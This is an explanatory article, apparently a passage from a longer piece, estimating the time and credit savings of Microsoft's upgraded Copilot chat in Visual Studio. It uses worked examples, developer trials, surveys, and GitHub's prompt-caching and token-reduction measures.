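Microsoft counted tasks rather than the time that Windows Central wrote about. A developer who hands a task to Copilot may spend time writing the instruction, waiting for the agent, checking the result and, if it is wrong, repairing it. Fewer failures directly reduce only the repair time.

### From failures to minutes

The average time per task is

T = i + w + c + f × r

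where *i*, *w* and *c* are the minutes a developer spends instructing, waiting and checking, *f* is the share of tasks that fail, and *r* is the number of minutes needed to repair a failure. Microsoft's test supplies only *f*, which was 34.4% with the old chat and 21.0% with the new one.

Suppose a developer gives Copilot 100 tasks, spends 10 minutes checking each result and needs 40 minutes to repair each failure. Leaving aside for now the time spent instructing Copilot and waiting for it, checking takes 1,000 minutes with either chat. Repairs take 1,376 minutes with the old chat and 841 with the new one. The total therefore falls from about 2,376 minutes to 1,841, a saving of nearly nine hours, or 23%.

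These times are invented, and the saving depends heavily on them.

| Checking per task | Repair per failure | Old chat, 100 tasks | New chat, 100 tasks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 2,376 minutes | 1,841 minutes | 23% |
| 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 4,376 minutes | 3,841 minutes | 12% |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 1,344 minutes | 1,210 minutes | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 120 minutes | 5,127 minutes | 3,522 minutes | 31% |

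The new chat saves 535 minutes in both of the first two rows, but this is a smaller share of the total in the second, where checking takes longer. If developers spend as long verifying AI-written code as writing code, as Windows Central reported, the second row may be closer to their experience. The third row applies to failures that a developer can fix with a second prompt, which Microsoft's benchmark probably didn't allow. The saving in this example cannot exceed 39%, however long repairs take, because failures fell by 39%.

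Adding five minutes per task for instructing Copilot and waiting for it would lower the saving in the first row from 23% to 19%. The new chat may also work faster or slower than the old one, and Microsoft does not appear to have published how long the 157 tasks took with either.

Luck also affects the result. If 10 tasks were solved only in the old chat and 31 only in the new one, the average gain on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 33. With the first row's times, the saving would be between 10% and 35%. The upgrade would also save less time with a stronger model. If the model failed 17 of the 157 tasks in the old chat and 10 in the new one, the saving would be 12%.

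The example assumes that the developer notices every failure. Suppose instead that a tenth of the changes that pass the tests contain a hidden fault, and that each fault takes four hours to trace and fix once customers complain. The new chat produces more passing changes and therefore more hidden faults, about 7.9 per 100 tasks compared with 6.6. The saving shrinks from 535 minutes to 214, or 5% of the total. This calculation is biased against the new chat because it assumes that developers who repair failures by hand never leave hidden faults. If their repairs contained hidden faults at the same rate, the saving would return to 535 minutes.

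The comparison so far is between two versions of Copilot, but developers can also work without AI. If repairing a failure means redoing the task by hand, a task would take 40 minutes without AI. With 30 minutes of checking, a task would take about 44 minutes on average with the old chat and 38 with the new one, so the old chat would be slightly slower than working without AI and the new one slightly faster. With 10 minutes of checking, both versions would be much faster than working without AI.

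### Trials with developers

METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems, has run two trials of whether AI saves developers time. The first used tools from February to June 2025, so its result is now largely out of date. Sixteen experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers nevertheless believed that AI had sped them up, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study that reviews earlier research. People who say that a new assistant saves them time may therefore be wrong.

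METR began the second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

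METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they did other work while an agent was running. METR thinks AI likely helped developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

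Both trials compared AI with no AI. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI tools, which is closer to the choice between the old and new chat. In April and May 2025, 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot spent 40 minutes with it and 40 minutes with OpenHands, a coding agent. Copilot suggested code and answered questions, but the students had to set up the project and run the code themselves. They solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands.

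Students spent 25.1 minutes on a correct solution with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands. OpenHands took 27.9 minutes in total, including the time the agent worked alone. The students had about 15 minutes free per task, but they did not get the solution any sooner. A developer can use that time to review a colleague's code, though one student reported just sitting there while the agent worked.

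The averages leave out incorrect and unfinished solutions. If each student attempted one task with each tool, the averages cover only 5 solutions with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. Three of the four researchers worked at All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The students' two tools also differed more than the old and new versions of Copilot in Visual Studio, where the old chat was already an agent and the share of solved tasks rose from 66% to 79%. Visual Studio users should therefore save less than these students did.

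*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), a larger and more recent study from inside Microsoft, followed tens of thousands of the company's engineers from January to April 2026. During this time many began using Claude Code or Copilot CLI, which runs on the harness that Visual Studio later adopted. The researchers predicted how many pull requests the early adopters would have merged without these tools, based on engineers who used neither. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%, and the gain showed no clear decline over the four months.

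Microsoft's engineers in this study already had Copilot in their editors, so the 24% is a gain on top of what the older Copilot features gave them. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks when they used no such tool. For its rival Claude Code, the increase was 11.4%.

But the number of merged pull requests doesn't measure time saved, because engineers may have split their work into smaller pieces or taken on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Weeks with at least five days of tool use had 50% more merged pull requests than weeks with none, but engineers also open the tool more often when they have a lot of code to write. Early adopters chose to use the tool, so they may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the main analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no significant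 effect, which makes it less likely that the adopters' output was already growing faster than their colleagues'. All three researchers work for Microsoft, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

They also collected 609 survey responses from people who had attended an internal event about coding agents. Some wrote that they completed more pull requests. One senior developer said a typical assignment took 5 to 10 clarifying prompts, plus several more to report errors, and that each round took 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, the clarifications alone would take 50 minutes to two and a half hours. The developer still found the tool useful, because they could attend meetings and do reviews while waiting.

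Engineers who had used Copilot in an editor were more likely than others to try Copilot CLI, but their odds of continuing with it were 12–15% lower. Some may have preferred to stay in the editor. The November upgrade brings the harness to developers who prefer to work in an editor.

Earlier research is also inconclusive. *One Developer Is All You Need* summarizes two studies of older tools. In one, developers with Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster. In the other, a trial with 4,867 developers, output rose by 26%, mostly because of gains among junior staff. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants and productivity, appeared in the same month as the upgrade. The trials above fit its title, since they used different measures and had mixed results.

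### What developers report

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing how long developers take with the old and new chat. Detailed user reports since 10 November are also hard to find. Apart from the test, the main published example is the Visual Studio team's account of Copilot reproducing a fault in its chat window.

On 6 October, shortly before the upgrade, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, published *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The survey received 30,903 responses. Of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust, 48% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and only 6.6% said they trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

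Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of this rise may come from the answer options the survey offered. The 87% includes people who trust AI only when they can check its output or only for low-risk work. In the 2025 survey, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 33% trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. Someone who checks everything could reasonably have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind.

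ADTmag reports that 66% of respondents to the 2025 survey had met AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Endicott alluded to the same problem in Windows Central. The models have improved a great deal since the survey, so these percentages may no longer hold.

More recent evidence on time comes from Atlassian, which sells project management software. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% found their work noticeably smoother than before AI. Developers may have become more realistic, or may have forgotten how long the work used to take. The tools are unlikely to have become that much less useful while the models improved.

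Engineering leaders in the same survey reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output. If that is typical, timing only the person who types the prompt would miss some of the time spent on AI output. For example, a developer might save half an hour by accepting a change quickly, but a team leader might then spend just as long finding out why it doesn't work.

Questions about hours saved can also overstate AI's benefit, because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they created with AI, since this can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of two days. If the researcher would never have spent two days on it, AI has helped produce something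 of modest value in an hour rather than saved most of two days.

### Whether the new chat is quicker to check

In the worked example, fewer failures save the developer 5.35 minutes per task. That saving would disappear if each result took 5.35 minutes longer to check in the new chat, and would rise to 7.35 minutes if each took two minutes less. Small changes in checking time therefore matter about as much as the benchmark result.

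Shorter answers probably save less than that. An answer with 200 fewer words saves an ordinary reader about a minute. The saving is real if the missing words were padding, but one follow-up question about something Copilot left out would take more time than the shorter answer saved.

Redirecting Copilot during a task could save a whole repair, but watching for mistakes takes time. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the students saved time because they could ignore the agent for about 15 of the 28 minutes. A developer who watched the agent throughout would spend about as long as the students did with Copilot. It probably makes more sense to check once or twice early on, after the agent has chosen which files to change but before it has changed many.

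Subagent cards address a complaint from the same study. More than half of the students understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, and one had to ask OpenHands whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. A card that shows every step makes such questions easier to answer. Reading every card would slow a developer down, so the cards are most useful after something has gone wrong.

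Change Groups, a feature from the November update, helps later, when somebody reviews a pull request. It sorts a large pull request into groups of related changes, each with a summary and advice on what to review. Downie presents it as a way to see the structure before opening every file. In a pull request that changes 60 files, for example, 50 might only use a new name for a method, eight might contain tests, and two might change how a shop calculates its prices. A tired reviewer could easily miss those two in an alphabetical list. With the changes in groups, the reviewer can skim the renaming and focus on the price calculation.

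A reviewer may trust the grouping too much. If one of the pricing files ends up among the renamed methods, the reviewer may save time by skimming code that needed a careful read. Grouping also helps little with small changes. In the public C# benchmark from Microsoft researchers, the average fix touched about five files, which most reviewers can read without a guide.

Microsoft could measure these effects fairly easily by giving some developers a set of finished changes with planted errors, half of them in the old chat's format and half in the new one's. It could record the errors found as well as the time taken, because developers could finish faster just by checking less carefully.

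### What a request costs

Copilot charges by the token, and each model call repeats most of the previous prompt. *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, 2026) explains how prompt caching reduces the cost of this repetition. The model provider stores the results of processing the repeated beginning of the prompt and reuses them for the next call. Cached tokens can cost as little as a tenth of the normal price.

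For Anthropic's models in VS Code, about 94% of the input came from the cache. The average prompt for a Copilot call in June was roughly 125,000 tokens. If 94% of those tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the prompt costs as much as 19,250 uncached tokens. With an empty cache, it would cost six and a half times as much.

The cache works only if the beginning of the prompt is unchanged. For OpenAI's models, it usually expires by default after 5 to 10 minutes without activity. A developer who spends 20 minutes checking a result and then asks for a small correction could therefore pay the full price for the entire conversation. To prevent this, VS Code now asks OpenAI to keep the cache for up to 24 hours with supported models. With GPT-5.4, prompts sent after a pause of 40 to 60 minutes then used the cache about ten times as often. Caldwell and U measured this in VS Code, and Visual Studio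 may use different settings.

Changing a model's reasoning effort mid-session can also raise the cost, according to Caldwell and U. Since August, developers in Visual Studio have been able to choose low, medium or high effort for supported models. GitHub recommends low effort for simple work and high effort for difficult bugs and design decisions.

Tool descriptions also add tokens to every call. VS Code used to send a full description of every tool each time. It now sends only a name and a short description for most tools, and the model requests the rest when it needs them. This reduced the tokens in a typical user's session by about 9% with GPT-5.4, 11% with GPT-5.5 and 18% with Anthropic's models. VS Code also now keeps one connection to OpenAI open instead of making a new request for each step, which cut the typical time for a turn by 12–14%.

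Caldwell and U also report that each new generation of models tends to use more tokens per task than the last. Some of these savings may therefore only slow the rise in a developer's bill.

### GitHub's attempts to use fewer tokens

GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes four changes to the shared harness. GitHub tested each change by giving it to some users and not others, then comparing how many credits each group used.

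| Change | Fewer credits |
|---|---|
| Shorten repetitive output from installations, builds and tests | 5.5% |
| Stop adding a number to each line of a file that the agent reads | 3.1% |
| Shorten the instructions for starting subagents | 2.9% |
| Deliver the results of background work without an extra model call | 2.3% |

If the four effects were independent, they would reduce credits by about 13% together, but GitHub warns that they may overlap.

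Removing the line numbers was the simplest improvement. Older editing tools used the numbers to find the right place in a file, but the current tools look for the surrounding code. The numbers had stayed in the prompt, where they used up tokens every time the agent read a file.

Shortening tool output was harder. GitHub tried an existing program that trims the output of commands before it reaches the model, but the model sometimes needed the missing text and ran the command again or opened the full version. On average, tasks used more tokens and took longer. GitHub's own version trims only predictable text, such as progress messages, and leaves source code and most other output untouched.

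Another saving briefly made Copilot slower. GitHub had Copilot rewrite its instructions for subagents at half the length. The original advised caution about running agents in parallel, but the new version made this a strict rule, so agents that could have worked at the same time worked one after another. GitHub missed the problem in its tests but found it in the trial with users, and fixed it by adding one sentence to the instructions.

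Visual Studio should benefit from these changes too, but how much is uncertain. GitHub ran the four experiments in Copilot CLI and found that savings in one product don't always carry over to another. For example, stricter instructions for handling files had looked promising in Copilot code review but raised costs in Copilot CLI, so GitHub dropped them there.

### Cost per resolved task

An agent that fails still uses tokens. A sensible measure is therefore the cost per resolved task, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. The new chat resolved 20.4% more tasks, so the cost per resolved task falls only if the cost per attempt rises by less than 20.4%.

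Suppose an attempt with the old chat costs $1.00. The 157 attempts cost $157, or $1.52 for each of the 103 resolved tasks.

| Cost per attempt with the new chat | Cost per resolved task | Change from the old chat |
|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | $1.14 | 25% less |
| $1.00 | $1.27 | 17% less |
| $1.20 | $1.52 | About the same |
| $1.50 | $1.90 | 25% more |

It is unknown which row is closest to the truth. Abo Sheasha's chart of the test shows only the number of resolved tasks, and Microsoft does not appear to have published what the attempts cost. The 9.0 credits in the screenshot of the new chat don't show the cost of a repair, because they were spent on explaining some code. A repair would also need edits, builds and tests.

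In Copilot Studio, the new harness made more model calls, but their input cost less. The Copilot CLI usually used fewer tokens than its rivals. Neither comparison included the old Visual Studio chat, so the cost per attempt could have risen or fallen in November.

The 20.4% limit matters most to people with a fixed number of credits. If each attempt used 50% more credits, a developer who used up the month's credits would get about 20% fewer resolved tasks, even though Copilot succeeded more often.

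A company that also pays the developer's salary can afford a larger increase in the cost of an attempt. In the first row of the time example, the new chat saves 5.35 minutes of work per task. If a developer's time costs $60 an hour, the saving is worth $5.35, so an attempt that used to cost $1.00 could cost up to $6.35 without the company losing money. With 10-minute repairs, the saving is worth only $1.34 and the limit falls to $2.34. Both limits assume that checking takes no longer than before.

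A team can estimate its own costs without waiting for Microsoft. It could randomly assign 20 or 30 recent issues to version 18.11 or 18.12, use the same model for both, and record the credits used and the minutes until somebody accepts each change. That sample would be too small to detect a modest improvement in the success rate, but it would probably show whether requests had become twice as expensive. If the old chat doesn't show the cost of each request, the team would have to check its total usage before and after each task.
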